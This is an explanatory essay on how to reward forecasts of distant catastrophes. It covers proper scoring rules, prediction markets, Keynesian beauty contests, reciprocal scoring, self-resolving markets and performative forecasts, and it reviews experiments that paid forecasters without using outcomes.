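# Keynesian beauty contests as a way to score forecasts of long-term catastrophes

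## Why forecasts about 2100 are hard to reward, and what Scott Alexander proposed

In a Keynesian beauty contest, entrants win by guessing what the other entrants will choose. The economist John Maynard Keynes described one in 1936, in a chapter on why share prices behave as they do, and economists have since used the term for situations in which people profit by anticipating one another. In the autumn of 2021, a group of forecasting researchers proposed holding such contests deliberately, to get careful probabilities for events that ordinary forecasting competitions handle badly, such as a nuclear war that destroys civilisation before 2100. The blogger Scott Alexander brought the idea to a wider readership. Such a contest can pay its winners next month, without waiting to see whether the event happens, but it rewards entrants for agreeing with one another even if they are wrong.

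### How forecasters ordinarily earn their reward

Suppose a forecaster reports a probability p that some event will happen. Afterwards the organiser writes down the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and computes (p − o)². This is the Brier score, and lower is better. If the forecaster privately believes that the probability is q, the penalty she expects is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

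She can't change the last term. The rest is smallest when p equals q, so she does best by reporting what she believes. If she thinks an event is 10% likely, her expected penalty is 0.09 if she reports 10%, 0.10 if she reports zero and 0.13 if she reports 30%. Scoring rules with this property are called "proper", and many natural-looking rules lack it. For example, if the organiser gives a prize to everyone who put more than 50% on whatever happened, a forecaster who believes 60% has no reason to report 60% instead of 99%.

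Prediction markets achieve something similar through trade. A share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. At a price of 20 cents, a trader who thinks the event is 30% likely expects to make 10 cents on each share, so she buys, which pushes the price up. As Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Prediction Market FAQ*, a trader stops wanting to buy or sell only when the price matches her own probability. This is why people read the price as the crowd's estimate.

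Both methods need resolution, the point at which a question receives an official answer. The Brier score is calculated from the outcome, and a share pays either a dollar or nothing depending on it. Tereick, in *Creating short term proxies for long term forecasts*, a talk at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, gives three uses for resolution: organisers can pay people for accuracy, identify good forecasters, and give everyone feedback to learn from. The tournaments that the US intelligence research agency IARPA has run since 2010 did all three, with the Brier score as the reward. The organisers of a tournament about 2100 can't do any of this within the working life of its entrants.

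Tereick suggests asking about a nearer event that bears on the distant one. For example, whether an AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad within a few years might stand in for whether AI will surpass people at most mental work some decades later. But somebody still has to estimate how much the near event tells us about the distant one, and, as Tereick concedes, that estimate can't be checked early either. Stand-ins are even harder to find for existential risk. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, call proxies for long-run outcomes "elusive".

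### Two ways the payment fails

Interest rates are one reason that markets in such forecasts fail. At 5% interest, a share certain to pay $1 in 2100, 74 years from now, is worth 1/1.05⁷⁴ dollars today, or about 2.7 cents. A trader who knew that her share would win should therefore sell it to anyone who offers three cents. Prices for all probabilities from 0 to 100% must fall between 0 and 2.7 cents, so a 10% risk and a 20% risk differ in price by about a quarter of a cent.

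A decent fix is for the operator to invest the stakes, so that the winner collects the bet plus decades of growth. Alexander discussed this idea in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* in March 2021 and calculated how little traders would gain by correcting prices. At 5% a year, money in an index fund grows 131-fold in a century. A trader who also corrects a 5% mispricing ends up with 138 times her stake. If she put the same effort into finding shares that return 6% a year, she would have 339 times her stake. One Astral Codex Ten reader objected that beating the stock market by a point a year is far harder than spotting a 5% error in a quiet century-long market. That seems right, and it undermines the comparison with stock-picking, but it does less to show that many people would work to increase their return from 131 to 138 times their stake when they won't live to collect it.

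A trader can also sell early. In Alexander's example, a trader buys a share in "at least two degrees of warming by 2121" at 50 cents, a hot decade raises the price to 80 cents, and she sells at a profit. This works when information arrives gradually, but it doesn't help much with the presidential election of 2100, because most of the information will arrive in 2099. Alexander concluded at the time that prediction markets would probably lose much of their reliability "beyond a few decades".

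The other failure, which is unrelated to interest, is that nobody can collect a reward if the catastrophe happens. Consider a share that pays $1 if nuclear war destroys civilisation by 2100. If civilisation survives, the share pays nothing. If it doesn't, the holder is dead and the company that owes the dollar no longer exists. The share is therefore worth nothing to its holder in either case, whether the real risk is 1% or 60%. The Brier score fails in the same way. If only survivors compute and collect scores, then in every case that matters to the forecaster o is 0 and her penalty is p², so she does best by reporting zero whatever she believes.

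Ordinary bettors noticed this without doing the algebra. Another reader of that March post described the questions he most wanted markets to answer as "heads I win - tails we all lose". *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* quotes a remark that people bet against AI extinction because it is "free internet points, if I'm wrong I'm dead". More money will not fix the problem, because a busier market would only price a worthless share at zero more quickly. Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* that monthly trading on prediction markets had grown from millions of dollars to billions by January 2026, with sports making up 81% of the volume on Kalshi, one of the two large exchanges.

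### The newspaper contest

In chapter 12 of *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*, Keynes compares professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize goes to the reader whose choice comes nearest to the average preference of all the entrants. To win, a reader should pick the faces she thinks the others will choose, rather than the ones she likes. Since the others are doing the same, she has to think about what they expect each other to pick. Keynes called this the third degree, "anticipating what average opinion expects the average opinion to be", and he believed that some people practise the fourth and fifth degrees.

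Keynes meant the beauty contest as a complaint about the stock market. He pointed out that it makes no sense to pay 25 for an investment you think is worth 30 if you also think the market will value it at 20 in three months. Clever people therefore spend their days predicting each other's opinions instead of what a copper mine will earn, partly because most people discount distant gains very heavily. Keynes's investors will work hard for a reward that depends on opinion a few months away, but not for one that depends on the distant yield. So an organiser who can't reward forecasts about 2100 based on what happens might still be able to reward them based on opinion in the near future.

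Whether this method works depends on the evidence entrants can use. When they guess which face will be voted prettiest, they have only each other to go on, because prettiness is a matter of taste. With a question about nuclear war, they can all examine the evidence separately, and that might be enough to pull their guesses towards the truth.

### Alexander's isolated teams

Scott Alexander proposed a way to reward such forecasts in *Mantic Monday 11/1/21*, published on Astral Codex Ten on 1 November 2021. An organiser isolates a large number of teams from one another and asks each to predict what all the others will guess about, for example, the risk of nuclear war destroying civilisation by 2100. The team closest to the average wins a prize, which the organiser can award as soon as the guesses are in. Alexander had heard the idea from someone at a meetup and had no other source for it.

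Alexander argues that because the teams can't talk to each other, they need an answer that each can find alone and expect the others to find too. The easiest such answer is the right one, or at least the one the evidence best supports. He also suggests that a probability is roughly the figure that a smart person with a given body of information ought to arrive at. If so, asking a team to predict the estimate of equally smart people with the same information is a roundabout way of asking for the team's own probability. This argument depends mostly on the teams having the same information, and two of the objections he later raised come from relaxing that assumption or the assumption that the teams are equally smart.

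Alexander first addressed the risk that teams would converge on an arbitrary answer. The truth is a Schelling point, an answer that stands out as a place to converge, but so is any round number. If every team expects the others to answer "one thousand", then "one thousand" wins. He proposed hiring one expert to make an educated guess outside the contest and including her guess in the average. Her guess would have little weight among many teams, but it may be enough in principle, because each team gains by moving its answer slightly towards the one it expects from her, and gains again by allowing for the other teams doing the same.

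He thought it more serious that the contest penalises anyone who knows more than the rest. To score well, a team with a brilliant new argument about nuclear risk should ignore the argument unless it expects the other teams to think of it too. Someone who overhears Vladimir Putin planning a nuclear launch for tomorrow should keep quiet and report the usual figure, whereas in a prediction market she would buy every share she could afford. Sempere (2022) later made this complaint more generally in *Better scoring rules*, arguing that the method rewards forecasters for predicting which opinion will be mainstream among forecasters rather than for predicting reality directly.

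Lastly, the contest has to be a closed tournament. A market would end the teams' isolation by showing them all the current price. An open tournament would attract many poor forecasters, and the good ones would then win prizes by predicting the poor ones' mistakes. Keynes made a similar point about investors, that it makes a vast difference to a market whether the serious-minded or the game-players predominate. Alexander thought the method could work with a pool of proven forecasters like that of the Good Judgment Project, the team led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock that won IARPA's first tournaments. He had heard that the project was looking into the method.

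He had heard correctly. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), which Tetlock co-wrote, sets out almost the same scheme and is dated 31 October 2021, the day before Alexander's post. The method divides forecasters with strong records into independent groups and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. The paper names Keynes's contest as one of its precedents and addresses both private information and low-effort agreement, with remedies that depend heavily on the quality and size of the groups.

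### Chains of five-year markets

Alexander wrote enthusiastically about that paper two weeks later in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*. Prompted by a reader's comment, he also proposed a second way around the problem, which uses a chain of markets instead of isolated teams. Suppose the question is whether America will have a larger economy than China in 2100. A market that opens in 2095 pays on the actual answer. Another that opens in 2090 pays according to the price in the 2095 market, and so on back to the present. Nobody has to lock up money for more than about five years.

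Alexander admitted that an ordinary market open until 2100 already allows something like this, since traders can sell whenever they like. But he thought short links had the advantage of magnifying small disagreements. An analyst who believes the true figure is 52% when the market price is 50% stands to gain about 4% over five years, which isn't worth the trouble. If she can instead bet on which band the next price will fall into (45 to 50%, 50 to 55% and so on), she might double her money just by getting the direction right.

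The chain is sound for a single consistent reasoner, because the estimate she expects to hold later, on average, must equal her estimate today. Suppose she now puts the probability of a war at 10%, and thinks there is a one in four chance that news over the next five years will raise her estimate to 25% and a three in four chance that it will lower it to 5%. Her expected future estimate is 0.25 × 25% + 0.75 × 5% = 10%, the same as today's. If she expected it to be higher on average, she would have a reason to raise her estimate now.

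Markets consist of many people who know different things, and the averages of their beliefs don't obey this law. Allen, Morris and Shin (2006), in *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets*, give a short demonstration. Everybody sees the same public estimate y of some unknown quantity θ, and each person also has a private reading of θ with an error of her own. She combines the two by putting a weight w on her private reading and 1 − w on y, where w depends on how precise each of them is. Across a large crowd the private errors cancel, so the average estimate has weight w on the truth. Now ask everyone to predict that average. Each person knows that all the others have seen y, while her own reading is only a noisy guide to theirs, so she leans on y a second time and the truth keeps a weight of only w². After k rounds the average is

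(1 − wᵏ)y + wᵏθ.

Suppose public evidence points to 2 degrees of warming, the truth is 4, and public and private evidence are equally precise, so w is one half. The average estimate is 3 degrees. The average prediction of that estimate is 2.5, and the average prediction of that prediction is 2.25. After fifteen rounds, roughly the number of five-year links between now and 2100, the private evidence has almost no effect on the prediction.

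Those figures overstate the damage, because the simple case assumes that nobody learns anything between rounds, whereas seventy years of news would make much private knowledge public. Allen and colleagues let traders learn from past prices in their full model, but prices are still biased towards public information and adjust slowly when the underlying value changes. This happens because the traders care only about the next period's price. That is a simplification of actual stock markets, but a chained market creates such traders by design.

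Extinction does more harm to the chain. Suppose the risk of extinction by 2100 is 10%, of which 2 percentage points fall in the first five years. The next market will open only if people survive those five years, which has a probability of 98%. Even if that market prices the remaining risk correctly, its price will be 8/98, or about 8.2%. Today's buyers can collect only on that price, so today's link is worth 8.2% rather than 10%. The full risk is 98% × 8.16% + 2% × 100% = 10%, but today's price omits the second term because nobody would be left to pay or receive if extinction came in the first five years.

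Even 8.2% is too high. The 2095 link pays on the actual outcome, so its extinction share is as worthless as the one in an ordinary market and should trade at zero. The 2090 link pays on the 2095 price, so its extinction share should also trade at zero, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier link back to today. Alexander's example of the American and Chinese economies doesn't have this problem, because traders can still collect whichever economy comes out ahead.

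Alexander asked why the chain wouldn't work, and readers of Astral Codex Ten raised several objections. One warned that if a lot of money is bet on an expiring link and few people trade the new one, someone can profit by manipulating the new price, which settles the old bets. Another thought a single contract running to 2100 would do better, because a chain splits the same money across many small markets. Buyers of Alphabet shares, by comparison, may be paying for dividends decades away, and that market stays liquid because its traders have very different horizons. A third gave a 30% chance of nuclear war by 2030 and expected markets to disagree with him regardless, because every bet is conditional on the market still existing. Readers also criticized the isolated teams. One said the winning strategy was to shout "Let's all vote for X" and then vote for X, or, if teams couldn't communicate,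 to answer 50% to everything.

In his December 2022 Astral Codex Ten FAQ, Alexander was still not persuaded by long-range markets. He noted that a 4% mispricing on a question one year away isn't worth correcting if stocks return 5%, and that the problem is worse for a question such as whether there will be human-level AI in 2050. For 2100 he preferred tournaments of superforecasters, people with a record of top accuracy on short-range questions, because few people will bet on a year that most of them won't live to see. But the tournaments he describes update entrants' reputations after the event, so they can't yet reward anyone for being right about 2100 either.

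## What theory says forecasters will report when paid to match one another

Karger and colleagues explain the main weakness of their scheme with three imaginary forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie. An organiser asks them how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick Google search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They can't confer, and they win a large prize only if all three give the same number. If Anna and Bob answer 0, Charlie can win only by answering 0 too, however good his model is. The same is true of 100 million and 500 million. All three shared answers are therefore equilibria, meaning that no forecaster can gain by changing only their own answer. The organiser can't tell a good equilibrium from a bad one because she doesn't know the right number.

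Karger and colleagues rule out the lazy answers by assuming that Anna always does the modelling. Bob and Charlie know that someone in the contest does, but they needn't know who. Neither can then win with 0 or 100 million, so both do the modelling too. This works only if the prize is worth more than the effort and each modeller expects the other modellers to reach the same figure. The second condition is hard to meet for pandemic deaths over a century, because two careful modellers could easily differ by a factor of ten.

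The argument also depends on the all-or-nothing prize. In the version that the paper recommends for actual use, each forecaster earns more the closer she comes to the median of the other team. If a team of 50 has one Anna and its other members all answer 0, the median is still 0, so everyone on the opposing team does best by answering 0 as well. Laziness remains the best strategy until hard workers make up about half of each team. An average is more sensitive to a single answer than a median, which is why the lone expert in Alexander's version could in principle pull everyone towards her. The paper also proposes recruiting people who value their reputation for rigour, requiring visible contributions to team discussions, and having outside judges rate the written reasoning. These defences seem sensible, but they work by adding rewards for effort that the matching score lacks.

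### Evidence that only one forecaster has

Now suppose that every forecaster works hard to estimate an unknown number θ. They all start with the same beliefs about θ, called a common prior, with mean m. Each forecaster's work then gives her a private reading s of θ, with its own error. A forecaster who follows Bayes' rule moves part of the way from m to s, so her best estimate is m + k(s − m). The weight k lies between 0 and 1, and is higher the more precise her reading is relative to the prior.

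Let r be the weight she puts on matching the average report and 1 − r the weight she puts on being right. If she wants to minimise squared errors, her best report is

(1 − r) × (her estimate of θ) + r × (her estimate of the average report).

Suppose the others each move a share b of the way from m to their own readings. In a large group their private errors cancel, so the average report is m + b(θ − m). She doesn't know θ, but her best estimate of it is m + k(s − m), so she expects the average report to be m + bk(s − m). Her own report should therefore move (1 − r)k + rbk of the way from m to s. In equilibrium she uses the same share as everyone else, so b = (1 − r)k + rbk, which gives

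b = (1 − r)k / (1 − rk).

Suppose the public record points to 100 million pandemic deaths, a forecaster's own analysis points to 500 million, and k is 0.5. Her honest estimate is 300 million, and she reports it if r is 0. At r = 0.8, b falls to about 0.17 and she reports 167 million. At r = 1, b is 0, so she ignores her own analysis and reports 100 million.

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, derive the same result from a model based on Keynes's contest. They use a public signal with precision α in place of the prior, and private signals with precision β. The equilibrium weight on the private signal is β(1 − r)/(α + β(1 − r)), which matches the expression above when k = β/(α + β). They also prove that this equilibrium is unique when r is below 1. Collecting more reports doesn't fix the problem, because averaging cancels the errors in private signals but not the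 error in the public signal.

Reaching equilibrium takes many steps of reasoning, and actual forecasters may stop early. Each step moves a forecaster's report closer to what everybody already knew, as in the warming example, so the damage grows with the number of steps they take.

Karger and colleagues nevertheless conclude from a similar model that forecasters will report their own readings truthfully. They assume in a footnote that θ has a flat prior, with every value equally likely before anyone does any research. This makes k equal to 1, and then b is also 1 for every r below 1. Under a flat prior, forecasters have no shared starting point to move their reports toward. That might be roughly true of a quantity nobody has thought about, but forecasters of nuclear war or AI catastrophe start with published surveys, historical frequencies and a few famous numbers.

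The flat prior also matters for their advice to offer a larger prize, which they recommend because it induces more effort. With an ordinary prior, a larger prize also raises r, since forecasters care more about matching relative to being right. Raising r from 0.8 to 0.9 cuts b from 0.17 to 0.09 when k is 0.5, unless the extra effort raises k enough to make up for it. Morris and Shin point out that people also have less reason to acquire private information when they will make little use of it. An organiser who will learn the outcome in some cases can lower r by paying for accuracy in those cases, a mixture that Marinovic, Sørensen and Ottaviani (2011), in *Modeling Idea Markets*, place between beauty contests and prediction markets. She can't do this for extinction by 2100, so only the forecasters' own wish to be right keeps r below 1.

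### Can large teams solve the problem?

The paper answers the worry about private information by arguing that little information stays private when teams are large. Suppose a forecaster has read a useful article in an uncommon language. If each of the 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. She should therefore assume that the other team knows about the article and use it in her forecast.

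This is a decent reply for a fact that anyone would accept on seeing it, such as a casualty figure in a foreign newspaper. Even there, it depends heavily on each person having a 10% chance of finding the article. If the chance is 1%, the whole team misses it 61% of the time. The reply also assumes that these chances are independent, but people who search the same English-language sources tend to miss the same things.

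This reply is weaker when it comes to arguments. Suppose a forecaster is convinced by an argument that AI is far more dangerous than most people think, but only one in five people who hear it agree. Even if all 50 members of the other team know the argument well, only about ten will raise their forecasts, and the median will hardly move. To match the median, she should report what the unconvinced believe. A larger team doesn't help her, because the proportion who agree with her stays the same.

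### Paying for common knowledge

Computer scientists have studied the same problem under the name "output agreement". The best-known example is an online game that shows two strangers a picture and gives them points for typing the same label. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, point out that a player who recognises a woodcock may do better to type "bird", in case her partner doesn't know much about birds. They prove that every such game has an equilibrium in which both players answer from their common knowledge, which is what both know, both know that both know, and so on. This equilibrium is strict, so a player who departs from it alone does worse.

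They also show how reasoning about a partner can lead to an absurd result. Amanda and Ben must each answer a question yes or no, and they win if they agree. The correct answer is yes in state A (40% likely) and no in states B (35%) and C (25%). Amanda can tell only whether the state is A, and Ben can tell only whether it is C. If the state isn't C, Ben thinks yes is slightly more likely to be correct, so he says yes. When Amanda knows the answer is no, she thinks B is more likely than C, and Ben would say yes in B, so she says yes. Since Amanda then always says yes, Ben's best answer is always yes. In state C, they therefore both say yes even though both know the answer is no.

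This doesn't happen when the question asks for an average value and the penalty is squared error. The same back-and-forth reasoning then leads to the answer that common knowledge supports, again the b = 0 result. Waggoner and Chen prove that no scheme without access to the truth can guarantee a strict incentive to reveal anything more specific than common knowledge, unless its designer assumes something about who knows what. Nearly all such schemes also have equilibria in which everyone ignores the evidence. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2025) describes reciprocal scoring as output agreement between groups. He thinks a group median gives people more reason to use private information than a single partner's answer does, because it may be closer to the truth. But he doubts this is enough for an expert who knows something the other group probably doesn't.

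### A market that settles itself

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, try to do better by making some of those assumptions. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier reports, adds whatever she knows, and reports a probability once. After every report the market closes with a small fixed chance, say 1 in 200, so nobody knows whether she is the last. When it closes, the last few forecasters receive a flat fee. The organiser pays everyone else for improving on the report just before theirs, using the final report in place of the outcome. If the previous report was p₀, the new one is p and the final one is f, the payment is

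f ln(p/p₀) + (1 − f) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)).

A forecaster who moves the estimate from 5% to 10% earns 0.10 × ln 2 + 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.95), or about 0.021, if the final report is 10%. She loses about 0.017 if the final report is 5%. The organiser can multiply these figures by any sum of money. Someone who repeats the previous report earns exactly zero, so the market pays nothing if everyone does so.

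Letting later forecasters see earlier reports helps because it removes the reason to hide private evidence. Someone who overheard plans for a nuclear launch would no longer need to keep quiet, because the final forecaster will have seen her report and can work out how strong her evidence was. The final forecaster will also know things that she doesn't, but she can't predict whether this will raise or lower the final report. If she reports honestly and later forecasters believe her, she expects the final report to equal her own probability on average.

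A forecaster who can influence later forecasters has an incentive to exaggerate. Starting from 50%, she earns about 0.64 if she and the final forecaster agree on 99%, but only 0.02 if they agree on 60%, so she would like to push everyone towards certainty. The flat fee addresses this by ensuring that many other people report between her and the forecaster who determines her pay, so that their evidence almost eliminates her influence. The number of people needed depends on the quality of their evidence. Under the paper's formula, 45 later forecasters are enough to guarantee that she expects the final report to be within one percentage point of her own belief, whatever she reports, if each has evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. If their evidence points the right way 55% of the time, the formula requires 461. Evidence about the year 2100 is probably closer to the weaker kind.

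The proof that honesty is an equilibrium assumes a common prior. Under that assumption, two people who put the risk of AI catastrophe at 1% and 30% differ only because they have seen different evidence, and each should revise their estimate on learning the other's. People who have argued about AI risk for years and still disagree don't seem to fit this assumption. Lehmann notes that respondents in published datasets often start from very different priors. If a forecaster believes 30%, finds the market at 5% and expects the other participants to stay at 5% until it closes, whatever she reports, she loses about 0.20 by reporting her belief and does better to report 5%.

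The proof also assumes conditional independence: once you know whether the event happens, learning one forecaster's evidence doesn't help you predict another's. This assumption fails when forecasters have read the same essay. Suppose the essay should double the odds of a catastrophe, from 1 to 99 to 2 to 99. If ten people have read it and each treats the previous reports as fresh evidence, they double the odds ten times and end up at a probability of 91% instead of 2%. Careful forecasters would try to correct for the overlap, but they can't tell how much there is from the reported probabilities alone. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that ordinary prediction markets rely on the same assumption for honest reporting. Those markets, however, eventually score forecasts against the actual outcome, which penalizes the error.

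A more basic objection is that a market settled on its own price has no fundamental value. The paper describes an equivalent version in which people trade shares, and each share pays whatever probability the final trader sets. In an ordinary market, someone who knows that a share is too cheap can buy it and wait for the event. Here she profits only if later traders come to agree with her. Everyone would also be paid the same if they all said 90% when they meant 10%, and the paper notes that such a relabelling is also an equilibrium, though an implausible one.

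The objection doesn't refute the proof, since no forecaster can do better than honesty when the others are honest. But nothing outside the market will correct forecasters if they stop being honest or start from different priors. Srinivasan and colleagues mention that an organiser could put forecasters she trusts at the end. Their opinion would then determine what the shares are worth.

### Forecasts that change the risk

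So far we have treated the risk as a fixed number, but publishing a forecast can change it. Suppose governments take more precautions the higher the published forecast p, so that the actual risk becomes 0.30 − 0.5p. If forecasters publish 30%, which would be the risk if everyone ignored them, precautions cut the risk to 15%. If they publish 10%, the risk is 25%. The only forecast that matches the resulting risk is 20%, where p = 0.30 − 0.5p.

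Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this sort of feedback makes accurate public forecasts of the economy impossible in general. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, answered him with a theorem from topology, as did Herbert Simon the same year in a paper about polls that change how people vote, according to the survey *Performative Prediction* (2023). For a single probability, the idea can be shown on a graph of the actual risk against the published forecast, with both running from 0 to 1. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the forecast is correct.

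Finding that point is harder than proving it exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses that the forecaster must know how the risk would respond to every possible forecast, including how far people will believe her. If governments in the example above responded half as strongly, the risk would be 0.30 − 0.25p and the correct forecast would be 24%. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

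If the curve has a jump, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose governments act only on a forecast above one half, and the risk is 10% if they act and 60% if they don't. A forecast of 60% then lowers the risk to 10%, while a forecast of 10% leaves it at 60%. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gets around such jumps by letting the forecaster randomise. If she publishes 49% about four times in five and 51% otherwise, her average forecast nearly matches the average risk of 50%. Perdomo proves that an algorithm can find such forecasts efficiently, without knowing the curve in advance, by learning from repeated forecasts and outcomes. The method doesn't carry over to human extinction, which can't be repeated. Perdomo also shows that forecasts can pass every such test of consistency and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

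There can also be more than one correct forecast. If the example is reversed, the risk is 10% after a forecast below 50% and 60% after one above it, perhaps because an alarming forecast of war leads each side to mobilise. Forecasts of 10% and 60% are then both self-consistent. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models the actual probability as moving some fraction of the way towards the forecast. In the extreme case, where it moves all the way, every forecast is correct.

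Paying forecasters to match their peers doesn't determine whether they report a risk of 10% or 60%. Whichever figure they all report, they match equally well, the organiser publishes it, and it becomes the actual risk. More research doesn't settle which figure to report, because a forecaster who understood the situation perfectly would know that either will be right if the organiser publishes it.

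If someone could score the outcome, the Brier score would favor one of the two forecasts, but for a bad reason. A forecaster who publishes a self-consistent probability q expects a penalty of q(1 − q), which is 0.09 at 10% and 0.24 at 60%, so she prefers 10%. If the higher probability were 95% instead of 60%, its expected penalty would be under 0.05, and she would do better to publish that forecast, even though publishing it would make war almost certain. Whoever publishes the forecast has to choose between the two on other grounds, such as how many people would die.

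## Experiments that paid forecasters without using the outcome

If the theory is right, forecasters paid to match one another will move their reports towards what everybody already knows. Researchers can check whether people do this only by using questions whose answers will become known. They pay one group for accuracy and another for agreement, wait for the outcomes, and compare the errors.

### Ten questions about June 2021

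Karger and colleagues recruited 1,479 people in early June 2021 through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for research. They excluded 195 for reasons such as failing attention checks or rushing, which left 1,284. Each person forecast ten quantities for 30 June, such as the price of oil, the level of the S&P 500, the temperature in Central Park and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. For each quantity, they gave five figures, which they thought the outcome had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below.

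The researchers randomly divided people into three groups. In the first, the five people with the best Brier scores would win $100 each. In the second, the same prizes would go to the people who came closest to the average forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In the third, five people would win $100 by lottery, whatever they answered. Seventeen superforecasters took the same survey. The table shows how far each group's median error was above or below the lottery group's average error, in standard deviations of the lottery group's errors. A negative number means the median error was smaller than that average.

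| Group | People | Error of central estimate | Error of all five figures | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unscored | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

On the central estimates, which were the main measure, the reciprocal group did better than the unscored group (p = 0.001) and did not differ detectably from the Brier group (p = 0.40). This does not show that the two scores work equally well. With standard errors of about 0.05 in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of 0.1, about half the improvement of either scored group over the unscored group.

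The Brier group did better on the measure that uses all five figures (p = 0.03), but this measure penalizes forecasters for reporting uncertainty. It adds up the squared distances of the five figures from the outcome, so a forecaster does best by repeating a single best guess five times. The reciprocal group's typical range was wider than the Brier group's on eight of the ten questions and equally wide on the other two, which may explain much of the difference. If reciprocal scoring does make the full set of figures less accurate, that would matter for catastrophes, which lie at the extremes of most people's estimates.

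A more serious limit is that nobody in this experiment played a full beauty contest. The amateurs tried to match the superforecasters, but the researchers paid the superforecasters for accuracy on the real outcomes, not for matching other forecasters. The amateurs didn't know this. The researchers told them that the superforecasters would be scored against each other, but also that superforecasters are known to be very accurate, so the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. Lehmann points out that amateurs who regard the panel as a close stand-in for the truth have more reason to be honest than people who are predicting their equals.

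The forecasts suggest that people took the advice and thought little about the panel. Although the reciprocal group was paid to predict the superforecasters' estimates, its median was closer to theirs than the Brier group's was on only three of the ten questions. For new COVID-19 cases in India, the superforecasters' median was about 75,000, compared with 118,000 for the Brier group and 122,000 for the reciprocal group.

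The advice given to forecasters may have improved their answers as much as the score did. Lehmann reviews several experiments in which researchers assured people that a scoring method rewarded honesty, without explaining how it worked, and finds that this assurance reliably improves answers. In one, people asked hypothetically how much of their earnings they would donate said 77%, while people who actually had to donate gave 44%. A third group, also asked hypothetically but given the assurance, said 47%. In the Prolific study, both scored groups also read that the researchers hoped to discover new superforecasters, while the unscored group was told to answer as they would when talking with friends. This difference in wording probably explains some of the gap between scored and unscored forecasters.

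### Two teams with the same error

In the second study, run in the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of a dozen forecasters with excellent records and paid each person according to how close her forecasts came to the other team's median. The forecasters worked alone for four days, then shared their reasoning on message boards for the rest of the two-week study. They estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, and how many would die if the government immediately adopted each of 13 policies (eleven single measures and two packages). The difference between the two estimates is the estimated number of lives a policy would save. The true difference can never be observed, because the country either adopts a policy or doesn't.

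The teams had no contact with each other, yet their rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Together they expected a package of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, about 48,000. They expected a $20 billion vaccine prize to save almost nobody that year.

Nineteen forecasters completed an anonymous survey afterwards. Twelve said they had always reported their exact beliefs, and the other seven said they had sometimes departed from them, by about 15% on average. Seven said one reason was that their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's, even if it was wrong. Four thought the other team might be biased, and three thought they had information that the other team lacked. The equilibrium arguments predict such departures, but a forecaster who cared only about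 the prize would have made larger ones. This is somewhat reassuring, though the forecasters were reporting on their own honesty to the people who had hired them, and anonymity only partly removes the reason to exaggerate it.

Forecasts on the two baseline questions could be compared with actual deaths. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was 110,212, and the typical forecaster gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000 deaths. Almost 317,000 people had died by 29 September of that year.

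Reciprocal scoring could not have detected this error. A forecaster who foresaw 379,000 deaths in 2020 would have been about 100,000 away from her peers and would have earned less than someone who reported 280,000. The correlation of 0.83 can't reveal the error either, because it measures only whether the teams agree. If both teams underestimated the epidemic by the same proportion, they could still have put the policies in the right order, but their estimates of lives saved would be too low.

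Karger and colleagues compared the forecasters' ranking with later research, which supported it only in part. One study of European regions agreed with the forecasters that bans on large gatherings did relatively little, but several others found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single measure. Karger and colleagues reply that their hypothetical stay-at-home order was stricter than most real ones.

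Alexander also checked the order, in Astral Codex Ten, and thought it seemed "basically okay", but said a closer match with the science wouldn't have impressed him much. When he had tried to judge the same policies himself, he had decided that a paper by Brauner and colleagues was clearly the best and relied on its results. A forecaster could do the same and expect her counterparts to do it too. The forecasters did consult published epidemiological models, so the teams may have agreed partly because they read the same sources. If both teams had copied the Brauner paper's results, they would have agreed perfectly without giving policymakers any new information.

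### Markets that settle on their own price

Several researchers have tested self-resolving markets, which pay traders according to a price in the same market. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, asked six people to estimate the share of black balls in a virtual urn. In each of ten rounds, they randomly assigned three people to an ordinary market, which paid according to the true share, and the other three to a market that paid according to its own closing price. Every minute, each trader learned the colour of a ball drawn at random from the urn. The market closed at an unannounced moment after the fifth draw, so that nobody could profit by placing a large bet just before the end.

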